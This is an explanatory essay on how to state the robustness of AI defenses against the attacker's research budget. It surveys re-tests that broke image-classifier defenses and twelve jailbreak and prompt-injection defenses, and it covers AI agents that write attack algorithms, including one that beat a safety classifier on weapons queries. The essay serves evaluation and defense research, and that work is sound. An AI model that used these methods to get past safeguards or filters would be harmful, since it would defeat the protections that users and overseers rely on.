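# Stating the robustness of AI defenses relative to the attacker's research budget

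## What a robustness claim says, and what a research budget adds

Developers protect AI systems with defenses such as filters that screen what a model reads or writes, extra training against misuse, and instructions about which text to trust. A defense is robust to the extent that it keeps working when someone tries to defeat it, and a robustness claim expresses this as a number. The number usually comes from running some known attacks and counting how often they succeed. A developer could also make a different kind of claim by stating how much work on new attacks the defense withstood.

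Suppose a company sells an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads a user's email and can send replies. Anyone can email the user, so anyone can put text in front of the model, including an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. Instructions hidden in material a model reads, and meant to make it act against its user, are called prompt injections. A research group builds a filter that scans incoming mail and removes whatever looks like an injection. The group tests it by sending 500 emails, each with a different harmful instruction in wording from a published collection. The assistant follows the instructions in 10 of them, so the group reports an attack success rate of 2%. What can a customer who is considering the filter learn from this result?

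The same question comes up for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user.

### Two percent of what

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack achieves its goal, and these two shares can be very different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the published figure is normally a share of goals, despite the name, and that researchers can raise it by changing the rule for counting a goal as met. The filter's test used one email per goal. If it had used ten rewordings per goal and counted a success whenever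 any of them got through, the same filter would probably have scored worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want every rate to be based on a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals the test cases stand for, and what resources and information the attacker has.

The filter may also contribute little to the low success rate. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defenses, the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense in place. Any filter added to that model would have looked excellent against this attack. Readers need the attack's success rate without the filter to judge whether 2% is an improvement.

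Access is what the attacker can see of the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's responses, sometimes with its scores for each possible output. Knowledge of the defense is separate from access, and security researchers have a settled rule for it, Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this rule to machine learning even when the attacker has only black-box access. They allow the defender to keep only small secrets that are easy to replace, as a cryptographer keeps a key.

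The 500 emails fail this standard because their writers had never heard of the filter. They are fixed attacks, which the testers chose before the test and did not change in response to the defense. An adaptive attack is one "specifically designed to target a given defense", as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues put it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and it can be an altered version of an existing attack. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use. People developed existing attacks against existing defenses, so a new defense may stop an attack that would succeed with a small change. Researchers have broken many published defenses that had passed tests using only fixed attacks.

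So the group should try adaptive attacks. But "adaptive" means only that the attacker targeted the specific defense, not that they put in a certain amount of effort. A student who spends an afternoon rewording emails to get past the filter is making an adaptive attack, and so is a team that spends six months training a model to write them. If both fail, both can truthfully report that the filter withstood an adaptive attack.

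### Running an attack and inventing one

An attacker has two budgets. The run budget is the resources needed to run a finished attack method once against a target. The research budget is the expert hours, AI agent use, compute, queries to the target and calendar time that the attacker may spend developing a new method.

More running can raise the success rate of a method that has not improved at all. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

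1 − (1 − p)^n

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance of success per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries. For the email filter, the effect of repetition depends on how the 2% average success rate is spread across the 500 injections. If each injection has a 2% chance of getting through every time someone sends it, an attacker who sends 35 copies of any one of them has better than even odds of success. If instead ten injections always get through and the other 490 never do, repetition is useless for those 490 goals. A single test with one email per goal cannot distinguish these two filters.

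Counting tries is also a rough way to measure a run budget, since some tries take more computation than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. In their accounting, one step of a gradient-based attack includes evaluating 128 candidate inputs, while one step of a template attack needs one response from the target and one verdict from a judge. They plot the success rate against cumulative computation and read off how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. This measure is modeled on the "work factor" of classical security, the effort an adversary needs to breach a system. It improves on a bare success rate, but each curve describes only one attack method, and a better method would have a different curve.

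The same limit applies to a check that Carlini and colleagues recommend, doubling an attack's iterations to confirm that the success rate does not rise. If the rate stays flat, the testers have run this attack long enough, but they have learned nothing about methods that no one has written yet.

*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI coding agents write and test attack algorithms, illustrates the difference between a run budget and a research budget. A method there is an algorithm that takes a model and a desired output and returns a string of text to force that output. The run budget is the computation the algorithm may use on one attack. The research budget covers the agent's work of proposing an algorithm, coding it, checking its score and trying again. The two budgets differ in more than size. In one experiment, each research run had 100 iterations, and the agent tested its algorithms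 at 10^15 operations each, or roughly 10^17 in total if each iteration meant one trial. The final evaluation allowed 3 × 10^17 operations for a single attack, so by that count a whole research run used less computation on the target than one finished attack could. This excludes the agent's own computation, which may well have been larger.

Smartcard testers have made this distinction for years. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has evaluators rate an attack in two phases. "Identification" is the effort to create the attack and show that it works, and it ends in a step-by-step script. "Exploitation" is the effort to repeat the attack on another card, which evaluators assume is done by a different person using the script. Evaluators add the two scores at the end, but they must calculate them separately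 because the people who rely on the certificate need to know what happens once somebody posts the script online. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, because once one attacker has done the research, everyone who gets the method only has to run it.

### The two claims written out

The filter's authors made a fixed claim. In symbols:

S(D, a, r) ≤ s

D is the defense, together with the model behind it and its settings. The attack method is a, and the run budget is r. S is the method's success rate on a stated set of goals, by a stated test of success, and s is the claimed upper limit on S. In the example, a is the published collection of injections, r is one email per goal, and s is 2%. Ehghaghi and colleagues write risk in the same form, as a function of a model, an attack policy and a query budget. The claim may be true, but it covers only a, and the customer is worried about other methods.

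The obvious repair is to claim that *no* method with run budget r exceeds s. Cryptographers define security this way. A system is (q, t, ε)-secure if no algorithm that makes at most q queries and runs for at most time t breaks it with probability above ε. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, object that this definition counts the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. They give strong evidence that the usual security conjecture for the standard cipher AES-128 is false if read literally, because attacks exist that run much faster than it allows. Users need not worry, because finding those attacks would take far more computation than running the ordinary slow attack.

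Rogaway (2007) gives a simpler case in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. A hash function turns strings of any length into strings of one fixed length, so at least two different inputs must share an output. A short, fast program that prints such a pair therefore exists for every hash function, but for a good hash function, nobody knows how to write that program. When people call the function secure, they mean that no one can *find* a pair.

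The email filter has the same problem in a cruder form. Suppose that for each of the 500 goals, some possible email would get past the filter and achieve the goal. A table of those 500 emails is then an attack method that sends one message per goal and succeeds 100% of the time. Such a table very likely exists for any filter that lets ordinary mail through, so a claim of robustness against all possible methods would almost always be false, and knowing this wouldn't help the customer. The customer needs to know how hard it is to find the table, or a method nearly as good.

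A budget claim addresses this directly:

Pr[ S(D, A, r) > s ] ≤ d

Here A is the method produced by a research process with budget B, a stated level of access and starting knowledge K. A is capitalized because nobody knows in advance which method it will be. K includes the published attacks, code and details of the defense that the attacker has when the research begins. D, r, S and s mean what they did before. The research succeeds if it produces a method whose success rate is above s, and the new number, d, is the largest acceptable chance of that happening.

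Suppose B is 200 expert hours, the attackers can read the filter's code, s is 10% and d is 5%. The claim is then that such a team has at most a 5% chance of inventing a method that beats the filter on more than 10% of the goals. The two percentages are easy to confuse, but s is a share of emails, while d limits the chance that a research project produces such a method.

The claim needs a probability because the same research process can produce different results. *Claudini* reports two runs of the same process against the same model, which produced very different algorithms. The agent in the second run could not see the first one's findings. A single failed run doesn't show that success is unlikely, since a process with a one-half chance of success would still fail half the time.

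K matters about as much as B. An attacker who starts with a good library of earlier attacks can spend the whole budget improving them, and the agents in *Claudini* did much worse when they began with only one published method. The public stock of attacks also keeps growing, so a budget claim needs to include the date it was made.

When B is zero, the attacker can only choose from K, and the budget claim reduces roughly to the fixed claim. As B grows without limit, the budget claim becomes the claim about all possible methods, which is false for nearly every real filter. Between these extremes, d should rise with B for any attacker who uses the budget sensibly. When a paper calls a filter "robust" without stating a budget, readers can't tell what value of B the claim assumes.

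### Whether anyone should make the second claim

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness claim should state the size of the attacker's effort. The question matters for defense papers and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large amount of computation. They want to know whether a defense works, and they explicitly set aside how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptographers get from computational hardness and should not be described as having it. Carlini and colleagues likewise tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack takes. Another, practical reason for this position is that "Withstood 200 hours of expert attack"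 sounds like a strength even if the defense would have failed in hour 201, and a developer who wants a good result can always use the 200 hours badly.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks by their return, so defenders should aim to make attacks expensive rather than impossible. They mean the cost of running attacks, but the argument also applies to the cost of inventing them, at least until someone publishes the method. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least survive automated attack research, in which AI agents propose, code, test and improve attack methods in a loop with little or no human help. It does not ask authors to state a d.

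Testers can now estimate d, which used to be a mostly notional quantity, because AI agents can do some of the work of attacking a defense. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defense at hand. If that were still true, B would consist mostly of the hours of a few skilled people, and no one could run the same test twice, because an expert who has attacked a defense cannot forget what she learned. But AI agents have since found new attack methods. An agent can start again from the same K as often as someone will pay for it, and another laboratory can repeat the test at a known price.

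The two positions differ only when every attack fails, because a successful attack shows that the defense is broken whatever the budget. Nasr and colleagues say that testing can never prove a defense robust, only fail to prove it broken, so testers should try as hard as they can. A reader will then want to know how hard they tried, which B, access and K describe. The harder disagreement is about attackers outside the test. Writing the claim in symbols does not settle whether a failure by today's agents on a stated budget is good evidence that a patient human expert, or next year's agents, would also fail.

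## Why results against fixed attacks have not lasted

Researchers have several times re-tested a batch of published defenses by attacking each one with methods designed for it, and most of the original results did not hold up. The earliest re-tests concern image classifiers, programs that label a picture as, for example, a truck or an airplane. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

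Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. An accuracy of 0% means the attack works on every picture. The alterations must stay within a limit, often 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range for each pixel.

### Attacks that ignored the defense

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. A detector flags pictures that someone has probably altered, so that the system can reject them.

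The detectors did well against simple attacks. One, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the pictures altered by such attacks. Carlini and Wagner then ran a stronger attack that was not tailored to the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures but also flagged 28% of ordinary ones. Finally, they attacked the classifier and the detector together, with white-box access, and defeated the detector completely. The changes to the pictures had to be about a third larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

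The main change from the simple attacks was a new loss function for each detector. A gradient attack adjusts a picture's pixels step by step to improve a score, and the loss function defines that score. In the simple attacks, the score depended only on whether the picture fooled the classifier. In the new ones, it also depended on whether the picture escaped detection. Attacks of this kind defeated all ten detectors. Five had added no robustness, three had added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

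Carlini and Wagner needed more than one attempt to evade a detector that measures how much a classifier's answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. The detector still caught 60% of the images from the first attack they tailored to it. They found that their loss function varied too widely in size for the search to work, and they succeeded with a different formulation. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have passed an adaptive test.

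### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defense that spoils the gradient will look strong whether or not it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this explained the apparent success of most of the defenses they examined.

A defense might round each pixel's brightness to one of ten levels before the classifier processes the image. A very small change in brightness usually rounds to the same level and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Running the same attack for more steps won't help, because each step has size zero. Yet the classifier may be as easy to fool as before, since moving some pixels to the next level can still flip the label. To find such changes, Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they computed the classifier's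 output but replaced it with a smooth function when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

Randomness causes a similar problem. If a defense randomly resizes every picture, the gradient for one size may be wrong for the next, so the attacker has to average gradients over many sizes. Other defenses clean the picture through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back through it. Attackers can then restate the search in different variables, or approximate the gradient as they did for rounding.

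Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attackers broke six of those completely and one partly. The accuracy of a defense based on random resizing fell from 32.8% to 0%. Its designers had dismissed an attack that averaged over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The accuracy of another defense, which cleaned pictures with a generative model, fell from 46% to 9%.

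Researchers can check whether their attack is faulty. An attack that can change the picture without limit should always succeed. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. But researchers can misread these signs. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defense that kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain gray. The researchers who proposed the defense cited the graph showing this result as evidence that their gradients were fine.

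k-Winners-Take-All is the clearest case of extra steps not helping. This defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so the output jumps at tiny changes in the input. The original evaluation used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran one for 400 steps, but it made no steady progress and seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss around a picture, saw that it jumped between plateaus, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at every step. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. The new attack needed about two million gradient calculations per picture, but this computation was useful only because the researchers had looked at the plot and decided how to use it.

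### Adaptive attacks with too little work behind them

By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences and got past all of them, although most had already been tested against adaptive attacks. The table shows six of the thirteen.

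| Defense | Authors' result | Re-test | What the re-testers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50% accuracy | 0.16% | Averaged the gradient over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% | Removed an unstable calculation that spoiled the gradient |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% accuracy | 0% | Took more and larger steps, then added a different attack |
| The Odds are Odd | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Imitated the classifier's scores for ordinary pictures |
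| Mixup inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% | Included the defense's random mixing in each step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% accuracy | 11% | Aimed at one wrong label at a time |

The ensemble defense is a counterexample to the point about extra steps. The original evaluation used ten steps of a standard attack. When Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%, and with 250 steps it fell to 10%. Repeated runs and a second published attack brought it to zero. Most of the drop came from a larger run budget, and none of it required a new attack.

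In the other cases, somebody had to think about the particular defense. Even so, according to Tramèr and colleagues, every technique they needed was already well known, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own. In the notation of a budget claim, K was good enough but B was too small. The size of the shortfall is unknown because the re-testers explain their reasoning for each attack in detail but do not report how many hours it took.

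### AutoAttack as a common standard

One remedy for authors' poor choice of attacks is to give everyone the same good one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks, three that use gradients and one that does not, and each attack gets only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. The user has no settings to choose. AutoAttack adjusts the step size of its main attacks according to their progress, because badly chosen step sizes had spoiled many earlier tests. One of its loss functions is also unaffected when a defense rescales the classifier's scores, which can make the gradient vanish with other loss functions. AutoAttack is still a fixed attack, because nobody redesigns it for each defense.

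Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 classifiers the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

For one broad class of defenses this worked well. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack for a public ranking with more than 120 entries, and also listed the lowest accuracy that any other attack had achieved. For the top three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, that accuracy was at most 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the extra attack was another gradient method, but the gap is far smaller than the 40 or 50 points found in the earlier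 re-tests. RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers.

Croce and colleagues got this reliability partly by excluding from their ranking classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard attack works dependably on them. These are largely the features that obfuscate gradients. Croce and colleagues also ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where the software warns that its own result may be unreliable.

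Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed tool can do better, because for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks broke the defense completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. A good fixed attack can expose careless work, but once the attack is well known, a high score may only mean that the defense works against that attack.

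### Adversarial training as the partial exception

Two of the nine ICLR defenses held up in 2018. Both were versions of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimization problem with two levels:

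min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x is a picture with correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change to the picture, which must stay within the limit. L is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures. At each training step, the developer attacks the current classifier (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered pictures correctly (the outer minimum).

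A classifier can learn to handle a fixed stock of adversarial examples made in advance without becoming much harder to attack. When the attack runs during training instead, every weakness it exposes becomes training data, and the next attack runs against the repaired classifier. The developer in effect carries out an adaptive attack thousands of times before anyone else tries one. The method also leaves the gradient usable, so outsiders who attack the finished classifier learn something about its real robustness. Madry and colleagues argued, more speculatively, that a classifier that withstands a strong gradient attack should withstand most practical attacks, because nearly all large optimization problems in machine learning are solved with gradients. Their experiments were consistent with this.

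The claim that held up was modest, though, because the classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 re-test. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others. *VanillaBench* reports that robust classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Adversarial training also depends on the quality of the attack used during training. One of the broken ICLR defenses combined adversarial training with a coarse encoding of brightness, much like the rounding example, and had a reported accuracy of 80%. It was trained against a weak attack, and its accuracy fell to 30% in the re-test, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

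### Twelve defenses for language models

Attacks on language models are harder to automate. Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, and a small change of wording can change the output unpredictably, so gradient attacks are slow and unreliable. Many authors went back to testing with fixed collections of prompts. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using four families of attack:

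- Gradient attacks, adapted from image classifiers to text.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the more successful ones. The model also received the methods section of each defense's paper.
- Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attempts so far, using feedback from the target.
- People, in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

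They picked whichever attacks seemed most promising for each defense, and none of the twelve held.

Three of the defenses work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO adds an optimized protective prompt against jailbreaks, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

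Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. The other two defenses failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses with training an image classifier on a fixed set of adversarial examples, which had also failed.

Four defenses are filters that screen text for injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor let through at least 90% of the search attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. The last two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. In its original evaluation it missed almost nothing, but the attackers bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. A search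 designed without knowledge of the defense beat it in 76% of cases on one model, and knowledge of the design raised this to 95%.

The results also depend on the model behind the defense. The next table gives success rates on two of the models Nasr and colleagues used, for the benchmark's fixed attack and for the search attack, which could make up to 800 queries per test case.

| Defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
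|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so the seven defenses' perfect scores on that model are not evidence that the defenses work.

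Some of the headline contrasts also look weaker in the table. The 1% for Spotlighting matches a run on a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting gave almost no benefit even in that test. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting appears to help, since the search attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47%. The search varies a lot from run to run, so the true difference is uncertain. Nasr and colleagues, who think testers should not limit the attacker's computation, expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

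In one training run, the reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel scored uniformly badly at first, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded the defense as robust. Around the middle of training, the attack produced a few partial bypasses, and further training quickly refined them into an attack that worked.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported a similar result earlier in 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defenses they tested.

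### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defense and a model. The automated search attack succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. The human attackers collectively succeeded on all 29 and usually needed fewer queries.

The comparison favors people in one respect, because up to several hundred participants tried each scenario and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search attack had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search attack did. The contest also made the task harder for people in other respects, because they did not know which defense they faced, if any, and they lost points for long prompts.

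Most individual submissions failed. Only 0.4% succeeded against MELON on one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro. A developer could quote this as a very low attack success rate, even though people had beaten the defense.

The search attack left about nine of the 29 scenarios unbroken, and people broke every one of those. So with the tools of 2025, a failed automated search on this budget was poor evidence that a determined group of people would also fail. It was better evidence that a single attacker would fail, since the best individual did only slightly better than the search.

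### Unpublished failures and chosen targets

Published re-tests can make defenses seem to fail more often than they do. A team that breaks twelve defenses can write a paper about it, but a team that spends three months failing to break one usually has nothing to publish. Re-testers may also choose defenses that look weak.

In the 2025 re-test, Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, but they left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the attack could not have worked against such a design. Leaving these defenses out was reasonable because they suit only a limited set of tasks, and the researchers wanted scenarios that would test the defenses properly. Still, the failure of all twelve is less striking because the sample excluded the designs most likely to survive.

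The objection about selective reporting is much weaker for the older re-tests. Carlini and Wagner tested the defenses in the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues tested every ICLR 2018 defense that met a stated rule. Neither team could quietly drop a defense that survived, and Athalye and colleagues reported two that did. Across the two studies, 17 of 19 defenses failed at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses by hand, but say that they reported every result. A survey in which every defense held might not have been published, but seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses still failed at least partly after expert reviewers had accepted them.

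Breaking a defense shows that its published number was wrong, but the defense may still give some protection. With Mixup inference, accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without it, so the defense had added almost nothing. The one partly broken ICLR defense still stopped 55% of attacks.

The attackers were also unusual. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four main re-tests, and Florian Tramèr of two. Their success doesn't show that an ordinary criminal would have managed the same.

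Authors seldom publish a defense that failed their own evaluation, so practically every published defense has passed one. Most of those that experts re-tested were much weaker than reported. Passing a fixed test therefore does little to help a reader tell a strong defense from a weak one, even allowing for the selective publication of breaks. The re-tests don't show how likely the next defense is to fail or how much work it would take to break it.

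The re-tests have also covered very little of the field. The four main ones included 44 defenses, while by 2020 Croce and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers. Many of those papers propose defenses, and probably only their own authors have ever designed an attack against most of these defenses.

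## What AI agents can do as attack researchers

Few people can design a good attack on an unfamiliar defense, and they don't have time to attack thousands of defenses. An AI agent could do this work if it can read a defense's code, find the weak point and write the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this task with defenses of image classifiers.

### Breaking published defenses

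The agent gets the defense's paper and source code, 1,000 pictures, and a limit on how far it may change each pixel. It has to return altered pictures that the defended classifier labels wrongly. A defense counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning. The task is also real work that human experts did when they re-tested defenses over the past decade.

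Finding defenses to attack was hard. Carlini and colleagues screened about 612,000 papers and picked out 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated libraries or came without instructions. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 published defenses that had been rewritten for a self-study course to be as easy to analyze as possible.

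Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the defenses in real research code, the best result, and 54% of the course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and 75% of the exercises. Since the exercises implement ideas from the same literature, the gap between exercises and real defenses must come largely from the code.

The agent worked through four stages, and the results at each show where it got stuck. It first had to turn the defense into a function that takes a picture and returns the classifier's scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for 31 of the 51 defenses. It then had to make the function differentiable so that it could compute gradients, and it succeeded for 22. A single step along the gradient was a useful attack against 13, and a full attack of many steps broke 11.

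29 of the 40 failures happened before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. The later failures are more like those in the human re-tests. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but never worked out how to repair it. In one case it replaced the troublesome operation with a gradient it made up, the sum of the picture's pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. Giving the agent an earlier paper with a successful attack on the defense did not help much either.

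These scores date from March 2025, and the models are several generations old. The attempts cost at most $3.74 per defense. A model that handles old, messy code better would probably break more of the 51 defenses, even with no better ideas about attacks. The failure to diagnose bad gradients is more serious, because diagnosing them was the human attackers' contribution.

### An agent that writes attack algorithms

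In *Claudini*, released in March 2026 and revised since, agents do not take on one defense at a time. They try to improve the optimizer, the white-box algorithm that searches for a string to force a chosen output from a language model. The string consists of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The optimizer's score is the loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ)

The chosen output has T tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A lower loss is better for the attacker. Since e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a loss of 3 means about 5% per token and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

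In one experiment, the target outputs were random tokens. By default, the optimizer had 15 tokens to force a sequence of ten. The task involved no harmful requests or refusals, so the agent was working on a pure search problem.

A person starts the loop with a command that states the goal. In each cycle, the agent reads its log of earlier attempts and can consult a library of 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026, along with their results. It then designs a new optimizer, writes it as a working program and runs it on the benchmark, where it may not change the model, the string length or the amount of computation. It saves the code and records the main idea and what to try next. In the random-token experiment the agent had 100 trials, and a run aimed at a particular safeguard reached 189 versions.

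The safeguard was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether content violates a safety policy. *Claudini* tested the finished methods on 40 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen during development. The best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of them, and the best earlier method on 47.5%. With only 40 queries, either figure could easily be off by 12 points or more, but the gap of 13 queries is probably too large to be due to chance.

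The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. An attack succeeded if it made the model output one fixed word. An agent-written method succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The defense was not strong by then, since Nasr and colleagues had already broken a Meta-SecAlign model with a search that used no gradients. Surprisingly, the agent had developed its method on other models, using random tokens, and had never worked on prompt injection or on Meta-SecAlign.

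The algorithm transferred, although the attacker still needed Meta-SecAlign's weights to run it. Because the algorithm was developed elsewhere, a developer who measured research effort by counting queries to the defended model would have recorded almost none. The count would not have been zero, because the researchers used Meta-SecAlign when choosing the algorithm. It had narrowly missed the best scores in development, but they included it in their wider comparison because it did so well on Meta-SecAlign.

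The gap was wider in the first version of the paper, where the agents' best method reached 40% on the safeguard model and no earlier method exceeded 10%. The best earlier method on Meta-SecAlign scored 56%. Between March and November, the agents' score on the safeguard model doubled, but their lead shrank from at least fourfold to less than twofold because the earlier methods also scored higher. Those published algorithms had not changed, so their higher scores must come from the testing, whether from more computation, better settings, a different criterion of success or a strong old method missing from the first comparison. Anyone who compares an AI attacker with existing methods should therefore check how much effort the testers put into those methods.

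### Tuning, borrowing and invention

*Claudini* controls for this by tuning the settings of 25 old methods with Optuna, a standard program for Bayesian tuning. Every attack algorithm has settings, such as step size, and the ones its authors chose are rarely the best for someone else's task. Bayesian tuning uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next, but it cannot rewrite the algorithm. Each method got 100 trials. The table gives the average loss on new random targets. The agent had not used Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B during development.

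| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B (new) | Gemma-2-2B (new) | Average, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best old method, untuned | 3.41 | 4.05 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best old method, tuned | 3.16 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-written method | 4.17 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.85 |

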